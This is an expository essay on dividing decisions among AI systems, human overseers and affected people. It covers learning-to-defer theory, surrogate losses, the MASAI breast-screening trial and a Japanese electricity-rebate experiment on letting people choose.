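Surrogates are often wrong about what patients want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients and their surrogates the same questions about hypothetical treatments. The surrogates predicted the patient's answer correctly 68% of the time. Some bioethicists have therefore proposed a *patient preference predictor*, a statistical model that uses the preferences of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose.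 *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) suggests training a language model on the patient's own writing and records instead.

If such a predictor were right 80% of the time, 12 more patients in every 100 would get the treatment they would have chosen. Critics reply that knowing what similar people chose is different from knowing this patient's reasons. Some patients may also want their family to decide, even if the family is more likely to get it wrong. A hospital could ask patients who they want to make the decision while they are still well.

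Under the GDPR, an AI system that predicts a patient's wishes from health records could hardly decide alone for someone who is already unconscious. The patient can't give explicit consent, so the hospital would need consent given earlier or a law authorising the practice for reasons of substantial public interest. The hospital could still show the prediction to the patient's surrogate, who would remain the decision-maker as long as she used it as one piece of evidence about what the patient wanted.

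### The price of a right

Once an organisation knows *D*(*x*), it can calculate what a right costs in terms of its own welfare criterion. If *q*(*x*) is the share of cases that belong to type *x*, and *V*(*x*, *d*) is the value per case when *d* decides, then

price = Σₓ *q*(*x*) × [best *V*(*x*, *d*) among all deciders − best *V*(*x*, *d*) among those in *D*(*x*)].

In the worked example, a ban on fully automated decisions has no effect on types A and B, because the model wasn't going to decide them. Type C cases move to the next best decider, the jobseeker, which lowers the value of each from 8.4 to 7.7. This loss of 0.7 per type C case averages 0.23 across all three types, and other rights cause larger losses.

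| Right | Average value per case | Price per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.63 | 0 |
| The model may not decide alone | 4.40 | 0.23 |
| The model may not decide alone, and a caseworker must take over its cases | 4.01 | 0.63 |
| A caseworker must decide every case | 3.91 | 0.73 |
| Nobody goes on the course without agreeing to it | 3.81 | 0.83 |
| Jobseekers decide every case | 3.63 | 1.00 |

In the fifth row, consent is a veto, as in medicine. In type B the caseworker first chooses whom to admit, and those people can then refuse. If her judgement and theirs are independent among equally suited people, type B scores about 0.8. This is well below the 2.6 she scores alone, because half of the suited people she admits refuse, but better than the 0.3 that jobseekers score without her.

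The effect of a right to demand a human, as in the UK, depends on who uses it. In type C, an unsuited person gains 3.7 on average when the caseworker replaces the model, and a suited person loses 2.5. The right therefore does more good than harm overall only if more than about 40% of the people who use it are unsuited. Only 10% of type C are unsuited, so they would have to ask for the caseworker about six times as often as suited people do. They might if they know the course is wrong for them, but then they could decline the place.

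These figures are most useful for choosing between ways to honour the same right. If the aim is that no machine should have the final say, letting jobseekers decide type C cases adds a loss of 0.7 per case, compared with 1.88 if the caseworker decides. An agency would need a good reason to choose the caseworker. Where liberty is at stake, Susienka's argument might be such a reason, since a community that leaves people to fend for themselves hasn't taken responsibility for them either.

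The calculated loss from a restriction depends on the estimates used. If the harm to an unsuited person is 12 instead of 6, the loss from the ban is 0.4 per type C case instead of 0.7. The formula can never give a negative loss, but a real organisation may gain from a restriction that prevents its mistakes. For example, the organisation that confused types A and B averaged 3.77, and a law requiring caseworkers to decide everything would have raised this to 3.91.

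We can't tell whether people have a right from what it costs to respect it. An agency may not break the law because compliance costs 0.23 per case, and a patient may refuse an operation however much good it would do. A legislature can reasonably ask what a right would cost before creating it. But it would still need a moral argument to decide how much is too much, and someone who believes the right is absolute won't accept any figure.

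The formula also leaves out how the losses come about. When 100 people in type C choose for themselves, nine turn down a course that would have suited them. When the caseworker decides, she turns away 18 such people. The formula counts each loss as 10, even though the nine made their own mistake and the 18 had no say. A person who cares about rights may think that having a say matters more than the difference between nine and 18.

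## Dividing cases between an AI system and a human overseer

The law often allows either an AI system or a human overseer to decide, and the affected person has no right that requires one or the other. The organisation can then ask, for each type of case, whose mistakes would do more harm.

### The deferral rule

A decider's *loss* in a case is how far the outcome falls short of the best possible one. For case type *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the AI system's average loss, *h*(*x*) the human overseer's, and *c*(*x*) the cost of asking her. Let *r*(*x*) be 1 if the system defers cases of that type and 0 if it keeps them. With *q*(*x*) as the share of cases that belong to the type, the average loss is

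Σₓ *q*(*x*) × [(1 − *r*(*x*)) × *a*(*x*) + *r*(*x*) × (*h*(*x*) + *c*(*x*))].

If the human has time for every case, each type should go to whichever decider adds less to this total, so the system should defer when

*a*(*x*) > *h*(*x*) + *c*(*x*).

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved a version of this rule for systems that pick an answer from a fixed list. If asking the human has no downside, such a system should defer unless its best guess is more likely to be right than the human's answer. Chow's older rule, which applies a fixed penalty to each refusal, covers the special case in which *h*(*x*) + *c*(*x*) is the same for every type.

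In the training example, the model falls 3.0 short of a perfect decider on type A cases. The caseworker falls 1.9 short, or 2.4 when her time is included, so the model should defer to her. On type C cases, the model falls only 0.6 short and the caseworker falls 2.48 short when her time is included, so the model should keep those cases.

These figures already reflect the caseworker's private information. Her average loss covers all the cases that look alike in the records, so it is lower if she can spot the people with heavy debts. Estimating it requires a record of how often she is right, but not of what she knows.

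### When human time is limited

Most organisations can't ask a human about every case that would benefit. They should rank cases by *a*(*x*) − *h*(*x*) − *c*(*x*), the gain from deferring, and defer from the top until the human's time runs out or the gain reaches zero. Deferring a case with a smaller gain in place of one with a larger gain would take the same amount of time and leave a higher total loss.

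In this example, a hospital's scans fall into four equally common types. The error rates are invented, and the only drawback of asking a radiologist is the time it takes her.

| Scan type | AI error rate | Radiologist error rate | Errors avoided per 100 scans deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2% | 5% | −3 |
| Faint finding | 20% | 10% | 10 |
| Blurred | 35% | 33% | 2 |
| Previous surgery | 10% | 4% | 6 |

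If the AI system reads every scan, it gets 16.75% wrong. The radiologists have time to read a quarter of the scans. Giving them the scans with faint findings lowers the total error rate to 14.25%. Giving them the blurred scans, where the AI system is least certain, takes the same number of hours but removes only a fifth as many errors, lowering the rate to 16.25%.

If the radiologists have time for half the scans, they should also take those of patients with previous surgery, which lowers the error to 12.75%. Adding the blurred scans lowers it to 12.25%. They should leave the clear scans to the AI system even if they have time for them, because taking those too would bring the error back up to 13%.

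Like the caseworker with fixed hours, radiologists who can read only a quarter of the scans have to give up one use of their time for another. They would spend any extra hour on the previous-surgery scans, so spending an hour elsewhere means missing the chance to prevent six errors per 100 of those scans.

The ranking can change if some scans take longer to read than others. Suppose a faint finding takes four minutes and a previous-surgery scan takes two. In 400 minutes, a radiologist can read 100 faint findings and avoid 10 errors, or read 200 previous-surgery scans and avoid 12. The hospital should therefore rank scans by errors avoided per minute, which puts the previous-surgery scans first.

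Error rates also give a missed tumour and a false alarm the same weight. Deferral might prevent only false alarms on faint findings and only missed tumours on previous-surgery scans. If a missed tumour counts five times as much as a false alarm, deferral is then worth 10 per 100 scans with faint findings and 30 per 100 previous-surgery scans.

### Why the AI system's uncertainty is not enough

A confidence score estimates only *a*(*x*), but the comparison also depends on how well the radiologist would do on the same scan. The AI system is unsure about blurred scans because the image lacks detail, and the radiologist adds little because she sees the same image. When a patient has had surgery, she may know from the patient's history that a shadow is scar tissue, so she adds more even though the AI system is fairly confident.

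Ranking cases by uncertainty gives the right order if the human's error rate is about the same for every type of case, and it can still be useful if the rates differ somewhat. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) tested two approaches on photographs of the retina, which doctors and an AI system checked for an eye disease caused by diabetes. Using the AI system's uncertainty alone to decide which photographs to send to doctors worked better than having the AI system read them all. Predicting the AI system's errors and the doctors' errors separately, and comparing the two, worked better still.

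The doctors got about 5.5% of the images wrong and the AI system about 4%. The best division of the images between them reduced this to about 3.5%, so leaving some images to the doctors helped even though the system was more accurate on average. The researchers found that division using images that several doctors had already graded, and a clinic that has to fix the division in advance may gain less.

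Part of the improvement came from extra opinions, because several doctors could look at each image that remained after the AI system had handled the easy ones. In the four-type example, assigning a second radiologist to the faint findings would be a better use of time than assigning a first radiologist to the surgery patients only if the second radiologist removed more than six errors per 100 faint findings.

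The AI system made no errors on about 40% of the retina images, which an average error rate would not show. A clinic that regards an AI error as ten times worse than a doctor's could still let the AI handle those images, provided the clinic can identify them in advance.

### Learning the rule from records

To apply the rule, an organisation has to estimate both losses from past cases. Each record needs the model's input, the human's answer and the correct answer. If there are only a few case types and thousands of records, the organisation can simply count how often each decider was wrong on each type. Images and free text are harder because no two cases are exactly the same, so a model has to generalise from similar ones.

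The simplest method is to train one model to predict the answer and another to predict when the human will be wrong, as Raghu and colleagues did. The organisation can check each estimate separately, and it can keep using the estimate of human error if it replaces the AI system. But Mozannar and Sontag point out that a model trained without regard to the human may become good at the cases the human already handles well.

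Suppose 60% of a hospital's images come from an old scanner and 40% from a new one, and the hospital's model is so simple that it can learn to read only one scanner's images well. Training for overall accuracy makes it learn the old scanner's images, so it errs on 5% of those and 30% of the new scanner's. The radiologist errs on 6% and 20%, respectively. The hospital assigns each scanner's images to whichever of the two has the lower error rate, so the model reads the old scanner's images and the radiologist reads the new scanner's, for a total error of 11%. If the model had instead learned to read the new scanner's images with 5% error, and the radiologist had read the old scanner's, the total would have been 5.6%.

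A model flexible enough to learn both scanners would not have this problem. Simpler models need joint training, which adjusts the predictions and the deferral rule together. Ideally, joint training would minimise the total number of errors made by the AI system and the human. But training works through many tiny adjustments, which usually leave the error count unchanged, so the count can't be used to tell whether an adjustment helped. Researchers therefore minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth quantity that stands in for the count.

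Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more possible answer. For each case the model divides a total of 1 among the ordinary answers and "defer". If *s* is the share an option receives, the loss for the case is

−log *s*(correct answer) − *m* × log *s*(defer),

where *m* is 1 if the human was right and 0 if she was wrong. A larger share for the correct answer always lowers the loss, while a larger share for deferring can lower it only when the human was right.

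Suppose the faint findings have two possible diagnoses, one of them right 80% of the time, and the radiologist is right 90% of the time. Over many such scans, the loss is lowest when the shares for the two diagnoses and for deferring are in the proportions 80 to 20 to 90, or 42%, 11% and 47%. Deferring has the largest share, so the system defers. For clear scans the proportions are 98 to 2 to 95, so the system keeps the case, and in both types it does what the deferral rule requires.

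The general form of this agreement is called *consistency*. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) defines a surrogate loss as Bayes consistent if moving it towards its minimum always moves the resulting decisions towards the best possible ones. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their loss has this property. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any pattern, which the model in the scanner example cannot do.

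Mozannar and colleagues later constructed a problem in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule together make no errors, but the earlier methods they tried failed to find a good pair. They also proved that, even when a perfect linear pair exists, no fast algorithm can guarantee finding a pair noticeably better than a coin toss, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They gave a slow but exact method for moderately sized problems. They also proposed a new surrogate loss that reaches its minimum at a perfect pair if there is one, but they could not establish whether it was Bayes consistent. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) continued the search for losses with both properties.

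### More experts and other ways to use them

With several human overseers, the system should give each case to whoever has the lowest expected loss plus cost, including itself. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) extends surrogate losses to this problem, and Mozannar and Sontag's loss is the version for one expert. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) distinguishes training the predictor and the routing together from training only the routing for an existing predictor. An employment service that buys a finished model can train only the routing, so it can't make the model specialise in the cases its caseworkers find hard.

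The best expert for a case may also depend on what information the expert has. Suppose one caseworker errs in 20% of cases without skills test results and 8% with them, while her colleague errs in 15% either way. Without the test, the colleague is the better choice. But if using the test counts as three extra errors per 100 cases, the first caseworker's total with the test is 11, which is lower than her colleague's 15. Montreuil and colleagues show that the system should therefore choose the expert and the information together.

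They also found that a natural way to train such a system can fail. This method multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information. In their example, the penalty for using one expert is 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, and the penalty for using another is 0.20 either way. The right choice is the first expert without advice. But the multiplied loss is 0.60 for the first expert and 0.40 for the second, so the system picks the second. The first expert's high penalty with advice counts against her, even though nobody would use that option.

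Sometimes a human needs to judge only part of a case. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) divided the review of a scientific paper into ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. Language models scored all ten, and the researchers identified which human scores would most improve a prediction of the paper's overall rating. Across 3,408 submissions to a machine-learning conference, human scores on three aspects predicted the rating almost as well as human scores on all ten, with an average error at most 0.013 larger.

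Asking humans about the aspects where they disagreed most with the AI system did much worse. If a model rates every paper two points too high, the disagreement is large but easy to correct without asking anyone. A human's view is useful when it varies in ways the AI system's scores don't reflect and that variation affects the outcome. However, a language model extracted the test's human scores from existing reviews, so they probably match the overall rating more closely than fresh answers from reviewers would, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

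An AI system can also correct a human's errors if they are regular enough. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather forecast that is always too high. If the forecast is 3 degrees too high on average and otherwise off by about 1 degree, its average squared error is 10. An AI system whose own forecast has a squared error of 4 would never ask for it under the deferral rule. Subtracting 3 degrees reduces the error to 1, so the forecast is worth asking for if the penalty for asking is less than 3.

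The system has to learn the correction by asking the expert. While the correction is still poor, her corrected answers look worse than they will later, and if the system stops asking, the correction can't improve. The paper's algorithm allows for this when it decides whether to ask. On four test datasets, it had lower costs than seven methods that used the expert's answers unchanged. But a corrected answer is no longer the expert's decision, so a service that must have a human decide can't meet that duty by adjusting a caseworker's answer.

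The available experts and their reliability can also change over time. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps learning as it assigns cases, using feedback only on the chosen decider's performance. It occasionally picks a decider at random, because it would otherwise learn nothing about the ones it has stopped using. Under the paper's assumptions, its average extra loss per case, compared with the best fixed rule, is at most proportional to one over the cube root of the number of cases, so halving that bound takes eight times as many cases. Each random pick may give someone a worse decider for the benefit of later people, which is easier to justify for routine paperwork than for cancer scans.

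### Declining to choose a treatment

A biopsy can usually show whether a radiologist's answer was right. It is harder to check whether a jobseeker should have been given a training place, because the records show what happened either with the course or without it, never both. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adapts deferral to choices of this kind.

The policy can treat a person, not treat them, or abstain. The value of abstaining is the average of the two outcomes, as in a coin toss, plus a fixed bonus *p* for handing the case to a better decider. Picking the better option beats a coin toss by half the difference between the outcomes, so abstaining is better when that difference is smaller than 2*p*.

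In type A of the training example, admitting everyone is worth 2.0 and admitting nobody is worth 0, so a coin toss is worth 1.0. The caseworker scores 2.6, which is 1.6 more than the coin toss, so her bonus is 1.6. With *p* set at 1.6, the policy abstains when the values of the two options differ by less than 3.2. It hands types A and B to the caseworker and keeps type C, where the values differ by 8.4. All three choices are correct.

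A fixed bonus has the same weakness as Chow's fixed penalty. Suppose the caseworker had to interview type B applicants in a language she barely spoke and admitted half of them at random. She would score 0.5 after the deduction for her time, compared with 2.0 for the model, but the policy would still send those applicants to her.

To decide when to abstain, the method splits the records in half. On the first half, it finds the policy with the best results and others that do almost as well. It pairs the best policy with each of the others to create versions that abstain wherever the two disagree, then uses the second half to choose among these versions. Doubling the number of records roughly halves the guaranteed limit on how far the method can fall short of the best policy that never abstains. Ordinary methods generally need four times as many records to halve their limit.

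The comparison slightly favors the method, because it receives a bonus whenever it abstains and the method it is compared with never can. If the people who take over do no better than a coin toss, the guarantee returns to the ordinary rate. The guarantee also requires past treatment decisions to have depended only on recorded data, which is unlikely if caseworkers used what they learned in interviews.

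### AI triage in breast screening

The best evidence from everyday practice comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read every scan. In one group of the trial, an AI system gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each scan that scored 10, and one read each of the others, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI system also helped the radiologists look for signs of cancer.

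The final results cover 105,915 women who joined in 2021 and 2022. The main measure was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are found after a scan that seemed clear, either between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last one. The figures in the first three rows below come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the other two come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of such studies.

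| Measure | With AI triage | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | |

The trial was designed to test whether AI triage would raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it found that it would not. The results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they don't show that the rate fell. The increase in cancers found at screening is clearer. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, but the share found rose for invasive cancers and not for those that had yet to spread into surrounding tissue, which makes it less likely that the extra cancers were mostly harmless.

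The reduction in work is about what the triage rule would produce. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, which means roughly 110 readings per 100 scans instead of 200, or 45% fewer.

MASAI ranked scans by how likely they were to show cancer, not by how much a second radiologist would add. Risk is a reasonable substitute, because a second reader can't find a cancer that isn't there. In the retrospective study that describes the triage rule, the version of the AI system used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. It gave that score to only 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening or which weren't yet visible, so more than half of those scans would have gone to one reader instead of two. The trial suggests that this did little harm overall, perhaps because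 the AI system's help made each single reading better. MASAI tested the triage and the help together, so its results don't show the effect of each.

A radiologist still read every scan in MASAI. The trial therefore supports using AI to allocate human attention, which produced some of the gains in the retina study, but it doesn't test whether the AI system should decide the easy cases alone. ScreenTrustCAD, another trial in the review, comes closer to testing that. Compared with two radiologists, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers and AI alone found 2% fewer, and the trial counted neither result as worse than normal practice. Because radiologists read the same scans, no woman depended on the AI system alone. The review calculates an average across these two trials and a Korean one but advises against using it, because the trials addressed different questions.

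### What the records must contain

All these methods need correct answers that don't come from the human whose errors they estimate. If a hospital treats its radiologist's reading as the truth, her error rate is zero by definition and the rule defers every scan on which the AI system might disagree with her. Mozannar and colleagues suggest using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the correct answer and comparing another radiologist's reading with it. But a consensus can contain the same mistakes as the reading it is compared with, which is why the MASAI researchers waited to see who developed cancer. The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the results came out in January 2026.

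The human's past decisions must also come from comparable cases and conditions, which rules out the records of caseworkers who saw the model's score before deciding. If only senior radiologists read the faint findings, their error rate is a poor guide to how a junior colleague would do. Deferring cases also changes the records. Once the AI system handles all the clear scans, nobody learns whether radiologists have become better or worse at reading them, and people who see only hard cases may work differently.

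The closer the two deciders' error rates are, the more data it takes to tell which decider is more accurate. For faint findings, with error rates of 20% and 10%, separate samples of about 100 scans for each decider would make the difference twice its standard error. For blurred scans, at 35% and 33%, each sample would need about 4,500. A hospital with few records can therefore often identify the scans that most need a radiologist, and for most of the scans it can't classify, the choice of decider makes little difference.

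## Letting the affected person choose

An employment service can also let the jobseeker decide. It can't check whether each person chose correctly, but it can compare how people fare when they choose for themselves with how similar people fare when all of them, or none of them, get the treatment. Ida and colleagues built a method on this comparison and tried it on the electricity rebates they studied in Japan.

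### When free choice is best

*Takers* are people who would accept a treatment if given the choice, and *non-takers* are people who would decline it. A service can't tell them apart until it makes the offer. The effect of the treatment on a person is their score with it minus their score without it. For a given case type, let *k* be the share of people who are takers, *e*₁ the average effect on takers, and *e*₀ the average effect on non-takers.

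Under free choice, only takers get the treatment. Compared with treating nobody, this changes the average score by

*k* × *e*₁.

Compared with treating everybody, it leaves out the non-takers, which changes the average score by

−(1 − *k*) × *e*₀.

Free choice therefore beats both alternatives when *e*₁ is positive and *e*₀ is negative, which means the treatment helps the people who would take it and harms those who would decline. If *e*₁ is negative or *e*₀ is positive, the planner should make one decision for the whole type, and treat everyone if the average effect, *k* × *e*₁ + (1 − *k*) × *e*₀, is above zero.

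In type A of the training example, 70 of every 100 people take the course and gain 300 in total, an average of +4.3 each. If the 30 who decline had taken it, five would have gained 50 in total and the other 25 would have lost 150 in total, an average of −3.3 across the 30. Both conditions hold, so people in type A should choose.

In type B, the course suits 25 of the 60 people who take it and 25 of the 40 who don't. Its average effect is only +0.7 for the takers, but it would be +4.0 for the non-takers. Since the people who turn the course down would gain more from it on average than those who enrol, the service shouldn't leave the decision to people in type B.

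Choice can also be worse than either blanket policy. If the harm to an unsuited person is 12 instead of 6, the effect in type B is −2.8 for takers and +1.75 for non-takers. Free choice then scores −1.7 before costs, compared with −1.0 for admitting everyone and 0 for admitting nobody.

All this assumes that the service may put people on the course without their agreement. If it needs their agreement, free choice only has to do better than treating nobody, and how the course would affect people who decline it no longer matters. If the harm is set back to 6, type B passes this test by 0.4 per case before costs.

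### Judging a caseworker in the same way

Ida and colleagues apply these conditions to people who choose for themselves. The algebra is the same whoever makes the choice, so it also applies to a caseworker's decisions if the people she admits replace the takers and those she turns away replace the non-takers.

| Case type | Who chooses | Share enrolled | Effect on those enrolled | Effect on those left out |
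|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Person | 70% | +4.3 | −3.3 |
| A | Caseworker | 55% | +5.6 | −2.4 |
| B | Person | 60% | +0.7 | +4.0 |
| B | Caseworker | 55% | +5.6 | −2.4 |
| C | Person | 86% | +9.1 | +4.3 |
| C | Caseworker | 75% | +9.4 | +5.5 |

In type C, the course would help the average person whom the caseworker turns away by 5.5, so the service should admit everyone.

The conditions compare one chooser with the two blanket policies. To compare two choosers, the service has to multiply the effect on those enrolled by the share enrolled. In type A this gives 3.0 for jobseekers and 3.1 for the caseworker before costs, as in the original example. The effect on those enrolled would be a poor guide by itself, because a caseworker who admitted only five people in 100, all suited, would have an effect of +10 on them but would add just 0.5 per case.

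### Whether the act of choosing changes the effect

The derivation assumes that a taker gets the same benefit from the treatment whether she picks it or the planner assigns it to her, and that a non-taker does equally well without it whether she declines it or never gets the offer. *Choosing Who Chooses* writes the assumption as

*Y*(choice) = *Y*(treated) for takers, and *Y*(untreated) for non-takers.

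This may be false, for instance if suited people work harder and gain 11 instead of 10 when they pick the course themselves. For type C, free choice is then worth 8.61 before costs and 8.51 after them, compared with 8.4 for admitting everyone, so the service should let type C choose. But someone who used the formulas to work backwards from these averages would conclude that the course has an effect of −1.5 on non-takers, when its true effect on them is +4.3. They would mistake the gain from the takers' extra effort for harm that the non-takers had avoided.

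A service that randomly divides people among free choice, compulsory treatment and no treatment can find the best arrangement without the assumption. It can compare the three groups' average scores, which already include any benefit or harm from choosing. *Paternalism, Autonomy, or Both?* (Ida, Ishihara and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, stresses that its assignment rule is valid without the assumption. It needs the assumption only to explain why the rule works, by separating the effect on takers from the effect on non-takers.

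The assumption can also be tested by comparing 100 people who all get the treatment with 100 who choose whether to take it. For any outcome, the first group should include at least as many people with that outcome as there are takers with it in the second, because the first group also includes the kind of people who would choose the treatment. Ida and colleagues ran a formal version of this test on their rebate data and found no violation. This is fairly weak support, because electricity use varies so much between households that the test could easily miss a modest effect of choosing.

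### The rebate experiment

Electricity costs more to produce on hot afternoons, but most Japanese households pay the same price all day, so they have no reason to use less then. A peak-time rebate pays them to cut back. In the summer of 2020, Ida and colleagues tested one around Osaka and Nagoya with Japan's Ministry of the Environment. They invited households by letter and email, offered 2,000 yen for taking part, and randomly assigned 3,870 of them to three groups.

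| Arm | Households | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1,577 | No rebate |
| Treated | 1,486 | Automatic enrolment |
| Free choice | 807 | Enrolment for those who applied |

In the last week of August, enrolled households earned 100 yen for each kilowatt-hour they cut from their use between 1 pm and 5 pm, compared with their July average. Households in the free-choice arm had about two weeks to apply by email or prepaid postcard, and 37% did. Compulsory treatment here was much less intrusive than making someone attend a training course, since an enrolled household could ignore the rebate and couldn't lose money.

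The researchers scored each household by the value of the electricity it saved, including savings on future power plants, minus 291 yen for running the programme. They assumed that a kilowatt-hour costs 125 yen to produce at peak times, when households pay 25 yen. Wholesale prices had only occasionally passed 100 yen on summer afternoons, so the gains would be smaller on an ordinary day.

They then searched for the assignment rule with the highest average score. The rule could use five facts about a household: two ratios comparing its peak use with its use just before and just after, its income, the number of people at home on weekdays, and how capable it felt of saving energy. They ran the search twice, once with two options, compulsory treatment and no treatment, and once with free choice as a third. They corrected their estimates for the upward bias that comes from choosing and scoring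 a rule on the same households.

*Econometrica* published the paper in January 2026. The figures below are from the working paper's December 2024 revision.

| Policy | Gain per household, in yen | Standard error | Households enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0 | | 0% |
| Treat everybody | 121 | 99 | 100% |
| Let everybody choose | 181 | 112 | 37% |
| Target without free choice | 186 | 67 | 52% |
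| Target with free choice | 477 | 87 | 49% |

Targeting by recorded data and letting everyone choose did about equally well, and a rule that combined them gained more than twice as much as either. Adding free choice to ordinary targeting gained another 291 yen (about $3) per household for the season. The standard error was 79 yen, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the sum is small.

The best rule treated 31% of households, left 24% untreated and let 45% choose. It enrolled slightly fewer households than ordinary targeting did, so the improvement came from enrolling different ones. The households it left out were mostly larger and richer ones that felt less able to save energy.

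In the 2021 version of the paper, which used the same 3,870 households, the shares were 37% treated, 19% untreated and 44% choosing. The share left to choose hardly changed between versions, but the split between the other two groups did, which suggests that the analysis gives a less certain answer about who should be treated and who should be left out.

All these households had volunteered for a study. They used a little more electricity than their neighbours and had slightly higher incomes. They may also have paid more attention to the offer than most people would, in which case free choice would work less well for the general public.

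### Effects on takers and non-takers

The three arms also let researchers estimate the effects on takers and non-takers. Households in the free-choice arm scored an average of 181 yen higher than untreated households. Only the 37% who enrolled could have caused this difference, so the effect on takers is 181 divided by 0.37, or about +490 yen. Treated households scored 60 yen lower than those in the free-choice arm. This difference comes from the 63% who wouldn't have applied, so the effect on them is about −95 yen.

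These averages cover the whole sample and are very imprecise. Ida and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the three groups that their best rule created. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Decision under the best rule | Effect on takers, in yen | Effect on non-takers, in yen |
|---|---|---|
| Leave untreated | −738 (−1,795 to 319) | −69 (−843 to 705) |
| Treat | −187 (−1,293 to 919) | +600 (94 to 1,107) |
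| Let them choose | +2,203 (1,346 to 3,060) | −742 (−1,230 to −254) |

Both intervals for untreated households include zero, so the evidence for leaving them untreated is weak. Among treated households, only the interval for takers includes zero. For the households that the rule let choose, both effects have the sign that the conditions require, and neither interval includes zero. This group also produced about four-fifths of the total gain, since roughly 39% of its households enrolled and each enrolled household added about 2,200 yen.

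The treated households resemble type B. Households that wouldn't have applied saved enough electricity to justify the cost of including them, but those that would have applied may not have.

The estimate of −742 for non-takers is suspiciously large. A household that ignores the rebate costs the programme 291 yen and saves nothing, so its effect is −291. An average of −742 would mean that enrolling these households made them use more electricity at peak times, which is hard to believe. The confidence interval includes −291, so chance could explain the gap. Alternatively, takers may have tried harder because they had chosen to join, which would distort this estimate as in the type C example. In either case, letting these households choose would be right, because even at −291 it avoids the expense of enrolling people who won't respond.

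### Evidence from other settings

Other studies have found that the people who sign up for a programme are often those it is meant for. *Self-targeting* (Alatas and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of a cash-transfer programme in Indonesia. In some villages households had to apply and then pass an asset test, while in others households that passed the same test got the money automatically. Recipients were poorer where they had to apply, largely because better-off households expected to fail the test and so didn't apply.

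In *Selection on Welfare Gains*, Ito, Ida and Tanaka (2023) offered households an electricity plan with prices that changed over time. The households that responded most to prices, and so produced the largest welfare gains, were more likely to sign up. A household that can't cut its use at expensive times may pay more on such a plan, so it has a good reason to stay away. The rebate gave such households no reason to stay away, which may be why self-selection worked for only some of them. But good selection doesn't guarantee that enough households will sign up. Only 16% took the price plan without an incentive, and Ito and colleagues calculated how large an incentive to offer.

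Choice worked less well in a San Francisco pilot for people receiving SNAP, the US food assistance programme. Recipients have to complete an interview each year or lose their benefits, even if they still qualify, and those in the pilot could sign up for a text reminder. Zhou (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, estimated that recipients would have been better off on average if the agency had reminded those it could help most instead of letting people sign up, provided it could remind at least about a quarter of recipients. Signing up modestly improved results for white recipients but not for others.

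These estimates depend on the assumption that the recorded data explain who attends the interview and who would gain from it. The assumption is strong, because people who miss an interview may have problems that no agency records. The rebate experiment didn't need it, because the researchers assigned households to the three arms at random.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) describes an online experiment in which people could choose how much of a decision to leave to an AI system. The 243 participants bargained in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An Advisor suggested moves, a Coach commented on the player's own plan, and a Delegate made the move for the player. Players could ignore the help on any turn.

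When asked which kind of help they would want in future, 44% of participants picked the Advisor and 19% the Delegate. Yet groups with access to the Delegate seemed to do best. Their total gains exceeded those of groups without AI help in an earlier study by 8.4% of the maximum possible, compared with only 0.6% for groups with the Advisor. The Advisor's suggestions were about as good as the Delegate's moves, but players often changed or ignored them.

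The Delegate's gains are only suggestive and could be due to chance, with *p*-values of 0.10 for groups and 0.20 for individuals after correction for testing three kinds of help. Waiting for the model also took about 10 of the 60 seconds players had for each move, which put the Advisor at a disadvantage. Preferring the Advisor isn't necessarily a mistake, because some of the Delegate's benefit went to other players, who received better offers. Someone who cared only about their own winnings, or who enjoyed playing, could reasonably prefer to keep control.

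### Why people select badly

People can end up with the wrong treatment even when they know what would be good for them, for example through inertia. Suppose a third of the people in type A who want the course never return the form. The effect on takers is still +4.3, because those who enrol are a representative sample of those who wanted to. But the people left out now include many whom the course would suit, so the effect it would have on that group rises from −3.3 to 0. The benefit of free choice before costs falls from 3.0 to 2.0, which is no better than admitting everyone. A service that measured only its participants' outcomes wouldn't notice the problem.

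The service could instead enrol everyone in type A unless they objected. If a third of the people who wanted to decline never got round to it, free choice would still be worth 2.67. Inertia does less harm under this default because takers gain more from being on the course than non-takers gain from avoiding it. Ida and colleagues suggest that inertia may have kept some households out of the rebate programme, since 63% of those with a choice didn't apply for money they could earn without risk.

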